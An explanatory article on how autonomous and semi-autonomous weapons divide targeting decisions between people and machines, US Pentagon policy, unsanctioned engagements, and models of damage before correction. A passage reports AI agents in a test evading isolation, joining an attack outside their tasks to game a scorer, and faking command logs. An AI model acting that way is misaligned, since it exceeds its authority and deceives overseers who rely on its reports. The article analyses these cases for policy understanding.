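# Semi-autonomous and supervised autonomous weapons, the risk of unsanctioned action, and the cost in speed

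## How weapons divide decisions between people and machines

An autonomous weapon can find and attack a target without a person choosing it. Armed forces have had a few since at least the early 1990s, and some of the underlying technology, such as software that recognises targets on camera, is now everyday equipment in Ukraine. A drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the radio, and a machine can respond to an incoming missile faster than a person can. But a weapon that selects its own targets may attack the wrong one, such as a friendly aircraft or a civilian car that no person has looked at.

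Armed forces try to contain that danger by keeping a person involved. A *semi-autonomous weapon* attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved (the human is "in the loop"). A *supervised autonomous weapon* selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it ("on the loop"). A *fully autonomous weapon* does so with no person able to step in during the mission ("out of the loop"). To select and engage a target means to pick it out and use force against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that states have agreed on no common definition. Much of the public argument therefore borrows the American terms, which are defined by who or what selects and engages targets.

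### One attack, step by step

An attack is a series of separate tasks, and a machine may do only some of them. So, according to an article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US military research centre, anyone who calls a system "autonomous" should state which of its functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits work in practice.

An imaginary missile battery guards an airfield. Its radar sweeps the sky (search) and picks up a moving object (detect). Software compares the object's speed, height and radio signals with stored profiles and labels it an enemy drone (identify). A person or a machine chooses this object over the two others on the screen as the target (select), and a person may have to agree (approve). The launcher fires. The missile steers itself, or takes steering commands from the ground, until it hits (guide). A person or a machine then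 checks what it hit and whether a second shot is necessary (assess).

| Step | Semi-autonomous | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, detect, identify | Machine may do all of it | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Person, sometimes from a machine's shortlist | Machine; a person can overrule it | Machine |
| Approve | Person | Nobody has to | Nobody |
| Fire | Person, or machine after approval | Machine; a person can halt it | Machine |
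| Guide | Usually machine | Machine; a person may be able to abort | Machine |
| Assess | Person, often with a machine's help | Person, who can stop further attacks | Machine, or people after the mission |

The first two columns are mostly alike, but they differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the operator is asleep, distracted or cut off, a semi-autonomous battery makes no new attack, while a supervised autonomous battery goes ahead with the attack.

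The fully autonomous weapons in the last column still involve human decisions. Someone builds the weapon, chooses the area and hours in which it operates, and switches it on. But the last human decision comes before the weapon has found any particular target, so the person decides on a kind of target in a kind of place, rather than on a specific vehicle on a specific road.

### The Pentagon's definitions

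The American terms come from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the policy of the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued it in November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy on the subject. The department first amended *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) in May 2017. Its ten-year term expired at the end of 2022, as Lawfare explained, and the department reissued it on 25 January 2023.

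Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the reissue grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for officials, a list of ethical principles and a new working group, but no major new limits on weapons. The article quoted Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, telling reporters that the reissue was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch liked some of the new design constraints and objected to several of the altered definitions.

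The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", and a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It treats supervised weapons, whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", as a subtype of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service, however, uses "lethal autonomous weapon systems" for weapons with the human out of the loop and contrasts them with supervised ones, so the phrase may or may not include supervised weapons, depending on the source.

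A missile that hunts down its own target usually counts as semi-autonomous. The directive places "fire and forget" missiles in this class, including those that lock on to a target only after launch. Such a missile flies to a patch of sea or sky, turns on its seeker and homes in on what the seeker picks up there. The directive requires the crew to use tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that the only targets in the seeker's field of view are the ones the operator chose. It does not require the missile itself to tell the intended ship from another that has sailed into view. The operator still selects the target, but does so through the aim and timing of the launch, and that selection is only as good as the crew's knowledge of what will be there when the seeker switches on.

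The phrase "specific target group" broadens the human choice further. The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft and a particular formation of tanks, and it rules out a general class such as one model of tank. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the swarm search the area for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation? If so, the drones select the targets, and the operator has chosen something close to "tanks in this area". The directive does not specify how tight a group has to be.

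A weapon can also move between classes with no change to its hardware. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can run the whole mission while a person supervises. But in a 2023 interview that Tan cites, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Users had chosen to operate a weapon capable of supervised autonomy as a semi-autonomous one. The directive takes a cautious approach to weapons with both modes and requires them to go through the approval process for autonomous weapons.

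The Congressional Research Service notes that the categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on technical sophistication. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, although it searches only for transmitting radars. The Altius recognises and tracks many kinds of object and coordinates with other drones, but it is semi-autonomous when a person approves each attack. Better software may make either weapon more accurate, but it does not change the operator's role.

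An outsider who examines the wreckage or the sales brochure therefore often cannot tell which kind of weapon was used. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this. The same uncertainty applies to the Russian V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence describes as choosing and attacking targets on its own.

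### What the directive asks for

The stated purpose of the 2012 text, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, was "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Failures include human error, malfunctions, bad code, jamming, decoys, degraded communications and unforeseen situations.

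The 2023 glossary defines minimising the risk of unintended engagements as reducing it "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level, which a weapon could reach by never attacking. The Pentagon therefore accepts some unintended engagements in order to have the weapon. Under the document, the officials who review each system determine how many to accept and who decides.

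The directive's central requirement on human control is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has no general rule that a person must approve each attack. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The judgment covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not include manual control. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone into an area that holds only enemy radars could meet this standard without seeing any of the targets.

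The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it prohibits no particular weapon. Tan thinks a natural reading is that the US military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, but concedes that the Pentagon has never directly said so. The wording supports only the weaker claim that three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it reaches the troops. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended, or else break off or request further input from an operator.

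Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this review, as are some supervised ones, chiefly those for urgent defence against incoming attack. A programme manager in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer the semi-autonomous label. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch criticised that waiver in 2023, and Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each use of it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are, because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through them (DefenseScoop, 2026).

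### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year thereafter. The memorandum does not prescribe new definitions, but it requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results "and take corrective action as needed". This definition describes supervision and does not require approval before each attack. A weapon that fires by itself would meet it if an operator had a working stop button.

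In a letter that month, Senator Gallego (2026) objected to the deadline, doubting that 90 days was enough time to analyse how the changes might raise the risk to American troops. Gallego also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including incidents involving semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets, and warned that such an incident could lead the United States to lose access to bases and airspace abroad.

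The 90-day deadline, counted from 5 June, passed on 3 September, and the public record does not make clear whether the Pentagon met it. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an article on weapons reviews dated 23 September, describes the directive's approval process in the present tense, mentions no replacement, and lists revision of the directive's requirements among the "fashionable remedies" for slow procurement. This suggests, but does not prove, that the Pentagon missed the deadline. The law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but that notice does not go to the public. The 2023 wording remains the one to use unless a newer text appears.

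Congress, meanwhile, has been considering whether to write rules of this kind into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out what it contains. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to give it content. Weapons would have to:

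- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end an attack;
- include a backup mechanism for manual control;
- send their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

It would also write the directive's review process into law, set up a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The association reads the draft as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons. But the draft requires more than the directive does here, because a literal requirement that people be able to supervise and intervene would be hard to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can reach after launch.

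A committee's draft has no legal force until both chambers and the president agree to it, so the June vote does not settle which of these provisions will be in the final act. The draft called for a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, and that proposal was still unresolved at the end of November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the officials building the Pentagon's own version were planning for the possibility that Congress would pass no legislation for it.

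### Whether targeting software is itself a weapon

In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that it is outdated to treat a weapon as only the thing that flies and explodes, as every definition so far has done. The directive's test concerns what a system does, not what it is made of. Software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and decides when to strike is selecting and engaging "in exactly the sense the directive names", or will be once people stop approving its choices. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the program that commands one. If the definition covers only the drone, they say, the software that makes the lethal decision would not be subject to the testing and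 accountability that apply to the drone.

Ukraine's Delta system shows why Bondar and Mande think the matter is urgent. It began in 2016 as a digital map of the front made by volunteers, and now helps coordinate a force that flies about 400 types of drone. In the same paper, they urge the United States to build such software quickly and start experimenting with autonomy now.

Tan proposes a smaller change, which is to clarify the directive rather than overhaul it. The clarifications would specify how tightly bound a target group must be and where AI agents fit when they draw up plans and propose courses of action to a commander. But Tan also expects that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon, which concedes much of the CSIS argument. The two pieces differ mainly over whether the core definition has to change. On the wording, Bondar and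 Mande have the stronger argument for software that launches attacks without approval, since such software plainly meets the existing test. They are less convincing when they extend the directive to any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", because that phrase would cover much ordinary military planning software.

The definition of "fully autonomous weapons" matters to the companies that supply the software, because a contract that rules out such weapons forbids much more if the term includes the program that assigns the targets. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance.

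Neither proposal would do much about software that only recommends targets. The directive already allows a semi-autonomous weapon to cue targets to an operator and rank the selected ones, and it excludes systems that are not weapons. If a program proposes a hundred targets an hour and an officer approves each one, the attack is still semi-autonomous and no senior review follows. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 were particularly worried about this arrangement. They said that a person's approval may not amount to control when the software shortens the time left to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

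## What counts as an unsanctioned action

An unsanctioned action is any use of force by a weapon that its operators and commanders did not intend or authorise. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) similarly describes failure as a loss of control in which a system no longer behaves as its human operator intends. A missile can fail in this sense even when every part works, and a cracked casing does not count as a failure if the missile still hits the right ship at the right time.

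An attack counts as sanctioned only if someone with the authority to order it did so and it is the attack that person intended. The second condition is needed because an authorised attack can turn out differently from what the person intended. For a weapon that picks its own targets, the order is the decision to switch it on within certain limits.

### The Pentagon's narrower term

The directive's term "unintended engagement" has a similar but not identical meaning. In the 2012 version, it meant force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 version changed this to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the change narrows the term, which might no longer cover a weapon that hits its intended target but also harms civilians by wrecking civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that the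 change was meant to broaden the term to cover anything the weapon targets that it was not supposed to target.

Both have a point, but Human Rights Watch's comparison leaves out the end of the definition, which in both versions includes unacceptable collateral damage, so the loss is probably smaller than the organisation fears. The 2023 definition also adds cases. A missile fired at a friendly aircraft now counts even if it misses and damages nothing. The 2023 text also refers to what "commanders or operators" intended, where the 2012 text mentioned only operators, so an attack that the operator wanted but the commander did not can now plausibly count.

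The Pentagon's term, "unintended engagement", is about who or what the weapon attacks, but an attack on a proper target at the wrong time can also be unsanctioned. Scharre imagines an armed drone on patrol during a crisis that strikes an enemy target that would be legitimate in wartime, though nobody has decided to start a war. The Pentagon's term could be stretched to cover this, since nobody meant the drone to attack that target that day, but the definition does not mention timing. Unsanctioned action also includes hijacking, because the weapon's owners neither intend nor authorise a shot fired by an intruder. The U.S. Department of Defense lists interference by "unauthorized parties" as a separate danger from unintended engagements.

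### Accepted harm, unlawful orders and misses

Suppose a commander orders a strike on an ammunition depot, expects the blast to damage the house next door, and judges that damage lawful and acceptable. The damage to the house is sanctioned because the commander accepted it, even though nobody wanted it. If the explosion flattens the whole street, the harm exceeds what anyone accepted. The directive would class such unacceptable damage as an unintended engagement, and it is reasonable to call it unsanctioned too.

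A sanctioned action is not necessarily lawful. A commander who knowingly orders a strike on a clinic has probably committed a war crime, but the strike is sanctioned because the commander ordered it. The fault lies with the commander, and better control over the weapon would only make the crime easier to carry out. An attack by an operator who fires against orders is harder to classify, because it is unauthorised even though the operator controlled the weapon. Requiring approval does not prevent such an attack if the same operator gives the approval.

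Ordinary misses don't count as unsanctioned actions. Gunners know that some shells will land wide, and they choose the target and ammunition with that in mind. A shell that lands 30 metres from the right tank is a poor result from a sanctioned attack, provided the error is within the range the crew accepted. A missile that turns away from the tank and homes in on an ambulance is not an ordinary miss, because it has attacked a different target.

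### Where the causes enter

The directive's list of causes has hardly changed since the Federation of American Scientists reproduced it in 2012, and it omits when each cause takes effect. Timing matters for a semi-autonomous weapon because a person can reject an attack only on the basis of what is visible before approving it. The date of the original mistake matters less. If a faulty line of code was written ten years ago but the fault appears only in flight, the person approving the attack cannot notice it.

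Most kinds of cause can take effect on either side of approval:

| Cause | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A faulty radar shows an object that is not there | A seeker or steering fin breaks in flight |
| Coding error | Software puts a target in the wrong place on the map | Guidance software fails after launch |
| Misidentification | A classifier labels a civilian car as a military vehicle | The seeker takes another ship for the target |
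| Unforeseen surroundings | Reflections or interference look like an attack | A bus drives up to the target |
| Deception or hacking | A decoy appears on the screen as a tank | A decoy draws the missile away, or an intruder redirects it |
| Operator error | The crew enters the wrong coordinates | The crew could still abort but fails to |

A weapon can fire without approval if a short circuit triggers the launcher or an intruder sends the firing command. An operator can also give approval by mistake, for example by pressing the wrong button. Only a second person or a technical safeguard could catch that error.

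Testing reduces coding errors without eliminating them. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 after the most rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. Even at the lower rate, that would mean between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. Some errors appear only under particular conditions. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line, a situation nobody had tested. The table's rows overlap, so this case could be classed as either bad code or unforeseen surroundings.

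Approval works best against errors that look absurd to a person. In an experiment that Scharre describes, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune found images that looked to people like static or wavy lines but that trained image classifiers labelled as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A person who saw the image would reject the label, but would have no reason to if shown only the label and the confidence score.

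*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a military example. A trained system flags an unarmed person as a threat, a human reviews the video and sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the same software is part of an autonomous weapon, the error can lead directly to an attack. The example supports human approval, but it assumes that the reviewer has footage, has time to watch it and is willing to reject the system's assessment. Otherwise, an error that occurs before approval can go uncaught almost as easily as one that occurs afterwards.

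Useful evidence sometimes comes from outside the system's display. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system detected sunlight reflected off clouds and wrongly indicated that five American missiles had been launched. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and reported a malfunction.

Deception is harder to deal with because the enemy can design it to fool the human reviewer as well as the classifier. A good decoy looks like a tank to both. The enemy may even want an accident to happen. Senator Gallego's office says his letter also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit such incidents to threaten American basing rights.

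### Three hard cases

**A person approves a target that the machine has misidentified.** The software labels a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operator agrees to shoot it down, as happened with an American Patriot battery in 2003. The attack is unsanctioned even though a person with authority approved it, because the operator intended to destroy a missile and would have refused if the software had identified the aircraft correctly.

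This does not excuse the operator, who may have been careless. Not every mistake about a target makes an attack unsanctioned. If the crew approves an attack on one model of enemy tank and the tank turns out to be another model, the attack is still sanctioned, because the crew would have approved it anyway.

**An approved missile locks on to something else in flight.** This is the easiest of the three cases to judge, because approval to attack one ship doesn't extend to its neighbour. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, since the directive's definition depends on what the weapon "is intended" to engage, not on what it hits. A semi-autonomous weapon can take an unsanctioned action even when the person who approved the attack did everything right.

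*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates software that recommends targets to people from "last mile targeting", in which a weapon that has limited autonomy or has lost its link finishes the attack by itself. A reviewer can check the recommendation but not what happens in the last mile. According to Just Security, operators in Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could still adjust their flight paths and identify and prioritise targets after losing the radio signal. If an operator had approved a whole row of bombers, a drone that switched from one bomber to the next would have stayed within its orders, but a drone that switched to a fuel truck would have exceeded them.

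**A weapon follows its programmed criteria in a situation its commander would have excluded.** For example, software programmed to attack enemy armoured vehicles attacks one whose crew is surrendering, even though every component has worked correctly. Wood and Rebera argue that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants but miss reasons not to attack them, and that nobody can train it on every factor that might matter. They are right that no list of exclusions will be complete, but a person looking at a symbol on a map would miss many of the same reasons.

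A workable test is whether the commander would have approved the attack on the facts at that moment, under the orders and purposes of the time. Regret over the political fallout a month later does not make an attack unsanctioned, or every strike that a commander came to regret would qualify. The test can still leave the answer unclear. In an example from *Just Security*, a commander approves an attack on a tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. The commander may never have considered whether the drones should hunt the tanks one by one. The article suggests that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and finds it unclear whether the commander would be responsible for unlawful attacks that followed. A commander could remove much of the doubt by stating before launch what the drones should do if the formation breaks up.

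Whether these cases count as unsanctioned changes how safe semi-autonomous weapons look. In a hypothetical example, a battery's software proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them on misidentified objects. Reviewers reject 15 of the 20 and approve everything else. After launch, three missiles lock on to something other than the approved target, and four others hit what the reviewers approved, but in situations that the commander would have excluded.

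| What counts as unsanctioned | Total |
|---|---|
| Nothing that a person approved | 0 |
| Missiles that changed target in flight | 3 |
| Those, plus approved misidentifications | 8 |
| Those, plus attacks in excluded situations | 12 |

The same battery therefore made either no unsanctioned attacks or 12, depending on the definition. The strictest definition also overstates the benefit of human approval. Without reviewers, the battery would have attacked all 20 misidentified objects, so the reviewers prevented 15 mistaken attacks. Anyone who counts every approved attack as sanctioned would credit them with preventing all 20, although five went ahead. Under the broader definition, the value of approval depends on how often reviewers catch errors, which researchers can measure.

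### Malfunctions and learned behaviour

A malfunction is a departure from the design, in which a part breaks or code does something its programmers did not intend. This definition is harder to apply to trained software, because engineers do not specify the patterns a classifier uses to recognise a tank and may not know which ones it has learned. The classifier can mislabel a school bus as a tank even though nothing has broken.

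A system may also learn in training to competently pursue something its operators do not want. Labelling the bus correctly would keep the weapon from attacking it, but more accurate information would not fix this problem, because the system could have all the relevant facts right and still act against its operators' wishes. Ordinary reliability testing may also miss the problem, because the system performs well in tests and may behave differently once its circumstances change.

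The directive's definition of failure is broad enough to include such behaviour, since it covers any inability to perform "as intended or designed". But its list of causes does not mention training. The list dates from 2012, the year the rapid rise of deep learning began (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). The 2023 text does require testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior".

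A recent example comes from outside weapons. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI ran a hacking test on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, which were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, mainly to learn how to trick the test's automatic scorer. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained faked entries that showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes METR noticed were small tests, but a person relying on such a record to approve actions could have approved the wrong ones.

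This does not show that weapons now in service behave the same way. The agents were general-purpose models with days to work, access to shared computer systems and a score to pursue, and many had received impossible tasks by mistake. The recognition software in a typical homing missile labels images or radar returns and cannot make such plans. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so its origin is an inference even for these agents. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not automatically apply to another. The incident would be more relevant to software that assigns targets to many weapons if armed forces built that software from similar models.

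## How much damage a failure can do before it is stopped

A weapon that attacks the wrong target once may do so again, and how many times depends largely on whether anyone can stop it. Scharre bases his case for human approval on this point in his 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He uses *damage potential* to mean the harm a failing weapon can do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself.

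### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that complex weapons will sometimes fail, however carefully engineers design and test them. If that is right, an armed force has to ask how much harm a failure would do as well as how likely it is. For Scharre the harm depends on:

- the hazard of each attack, which is greater for a 2,000-pound bomb than for a taser;
- the firing rate;
- the time to correction, meaning the interval between the start of the failure and the moment a person's corrective action takes effect;
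- the ammunition the weapon carries;
- its reach, or how large an area it can search.

A semi-autonomous weapon waits for human approval before each attack, so the person approving it has a chance to see what the last attack hit and correct a mistake before the next one. One wrong attack therefore does not automatically lead to another. Scharre says the person "decouples" the attacks, much as a stock exchange's circuit breakers halt trading when prices plunge.

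Scharre accepts that people make mistakes, that an operator may notice a failure only after the first wrong attack, and that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control. He claims only that requiring a person to approve each attack limits the damage a failure can do. A low failure rate therefore does not settle whether an autonomous weapon is safe. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, which sets out an earlier version of the argument, describes hypothetical weapons that work perfectly 99.99% of the time but fail "quite badly" otherwise.

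The most doubtful step is the assumption that a person who approves attacks will correct a failure. Approval limits the damage only if the approver learns what the last attack hit, recognises it as wrong and stops the weapon. Scharre concedes part of this in a footnote, where he assumes that operators have enough information to decide and do not approve attacks as a formality.

### Four weapons with the same fault

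Scharre compares four weapons that attack enemy radars and could all carry the same seeker and software, so that the effect of human control can be separated from the quality of the technology. Two of them exist: the American HARM, a missile that homes in on a radar, and the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and crashes into them. The other two, both hypothetical in 2016, are reusable drones armed with missiles like the HARM. One needs a remote operator's approval for each target, and the other attacks without approval. Suppose the shared software has a fault that makes it mistake friendly or civilian equipment for an enemy radar.

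| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong attacks one weapon can make | How people can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes | One | Launch no more |
| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours | One | Launch no more, but perhaps without recalling those in flight |
| Semi-autonomous drone | Hours, though each missile flies only briefly | One per approval | Refuse the next target |
| Fully autonomous drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles | None until the mission ends |

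The crew has to fire a HARM at a known or likely radar, and the missile can go wrong only if a false target lies within its seeker's narrow field of view during its few minutes of flight. A Harpy also carries only one warhead, but it searches for more than thirty times as long and over a much wider area, so it is more likely to encounter a false target.

The two drones could be the same aircraft. When the semi-autonomous one detects something it identifies as a radar, it sends the operator the target data, perhaps with a picture of the surroundings, and waits for approval. An approved missile may still go astray, but it is a single missile with a short flight, and the operator can refuse the next request. The fully autonomous drone can keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

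A crew firing a HARM can consider whether the target radar is in a town, but a crew launching a Harpy does not know which radar the weapon will hit, so no one has weighed the risk to civilians near that radar.

A real drone has since come closer to the hypothetical one. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target by itself, using a map that people had drawn.

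Swarms weaken the distinction between weapons that can attack once and weapons that can attack repeatedly. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. Each drone could strike only once, but ten launched together can make as many wrong attacks as one drone with ten missiles. Stopping further launches does little to limit the damage once the whole supply is in the air.

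Even a single warhead can do serious harm. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks and had no link to it in flight. It failed to clear a building and blew up near sheltering civilians. Nobody could have corrected it, so only the size of its one warhead limited the damage.

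### A simple model

Some arithmetic shows how these factors combine. For a weapon that fires without approval:

*wrong attacks = the smaller of (ammunition) and (firing rate × time to correction)*

A hypothetical battery has 20 rounds and can make 12 attacks a minute. A fault makes its software label every object in range as hostile, and there are plenty of them. If nobody can step in, the battery makes 20 wrong attacks and runs out of ammunition after 100 seconds. A supervisor who stops it within 15 seconds limits the wrong attacks to 3, and one who takes a minute limits them to 12. A supervisor who takes two minutes prevents none, because the battery has already run out of ammunition.

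A semi-autonomous battery requires a different calculation, because it fires only when someone agrees. Suppose the operator approves each wrong target with probability *q* and shuts the battery down at the first refusal. The first wrong attack then happens with probability *q*. The second happens with probability *q*², because it takes two approvals in a row, and so on up to the twentieth round. The average number of wrong attacks is the sum of these probabilities:

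*q + q² + q³ + … + q²⁰ = q(1 − q²⁰) / (1 − q)*

On average, an operator who approves half of the wrong targets (*q* = 0.5) allows about 1 wrong attack, and one who approves nine in ten (*q* = 0.9) allows about 8.

| Arrangement | Average wrong attacks, one battery | 100 identical batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 20 | 2,000 |
| Supervisor who takes a minute | 12 | 1,200 |
| Approver, *q* = 0.9 | 7.9 | 790 |
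| Supervisor who takes 15 seconds | 3 | 300 |
| Approver, *q* = 0.5 | 1 | 100 |

An inattentive approver can therefore allow more damage than an alert supervisor, even though approval seems stricter. With these numbers, the two allow equal damage when the approver lets through three in four wrong targets. An approver who lets through 95% does about as badly as the supervisor who takes a minute to respond. Comparing the two designs requires knowing how operators behave, since approvers may simply trust the software and supervisors may be slow to notice what is going wrong.

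The averages do not show that an approver can prevent every wrong attack, whereas the supervisor in this example always steps in after firing has begun. The approver's chance of preventing every wrong attack is one in two when *q* = 0.5, but only one in ten when *q* = 0.9. An approver with *q* = 0.9 also lets the battery fire all 20 rounds about one time in eight.

The calculation overstates how well operator approval limits damage because it assumes that the first refusal stops the failure. An operator may reject an absurd target as a one-off error and leave the battery running. If the fault persists and the operator keeps approving half of the proposed targets, the battery will eventually fire everything it has. Approval contains a failure only if the operator takes a bad proposal as a sign that the software is faulty.

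It also assumes that the operator has the same independent chance of catching each error. Suppose instead that half of all operators refuse every wrong target and the other half approve every one. The average approval rate is still 50%, but the average number of wrong attacks rises from 1 to 10. Real operators probably fall between these cases, because someone fooled once by a display may well be fooled by it again a few seconds later.

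The model can account for hazard by multiplying the number of wrong attacks by the harm each one does, which gives the total damage. Reach affects the firing rate, because a weapon cannot attack what it does not find. A faulty Harpy drone might attack nothing over empty sea but soon find a wrong target over a busy coast.

### One fault in many weapons

The last column of the table assumes that 100 identical batteries, each with its own operator, all fail at the same moment. The case is extreme, but every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so identical weapons can fail in the same way under the same conditions. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when one fault makes many weapons, or several safeguards, fail together. Scharre therefore urges armed forces to consider the total damage that all the weapons of one type in operation at the same time could do.

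His example of a common-mode failure is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's mains power, and the backup generators started as planned. The earthquake also caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which came over the plant's 30-foot walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 generators. If each generator had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance of losing a given 12 together would be one in a trillion. But the generators stood in low-lying areas behind the same walls, so a single wave could knock them out together.

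A milder case occurred at sea in May 2025. According to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software when the boats rejected their inputs and idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and personnel spent the night towing them to shore. Armed boats that responded to a shared fault by attacking instead of stopping would have been far more dangerous, so a weapon's default response to a fault matters as much as how often faults occur.

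A common-mode failure can also disable a weapon's safeguards. An intruder who makes a weapon attack its own side may also be able to block the stop command if the same software controls both. According to Defense One, a software "kill switch" is useful only while the communications link works and the weapon still responds to commands.

The table's last column overstates the danger from faults that appear gradually. If a fault depends on an unusual radar reflection, batteries will encounter it on different days, and the first crew affected can warn the rest. Crews get no such warning of a fault that depends on a date or on a signal that an enemy broadcasts.

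### Why some failures will get through

Scharre's premise that complex weapons will sometimes fail comes from *normal accident theory*, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, there is "no slack or buffer or give" between two parts (Perrow, quoted in UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, 2016), so a problem in one spreads to the next before anyone can react.

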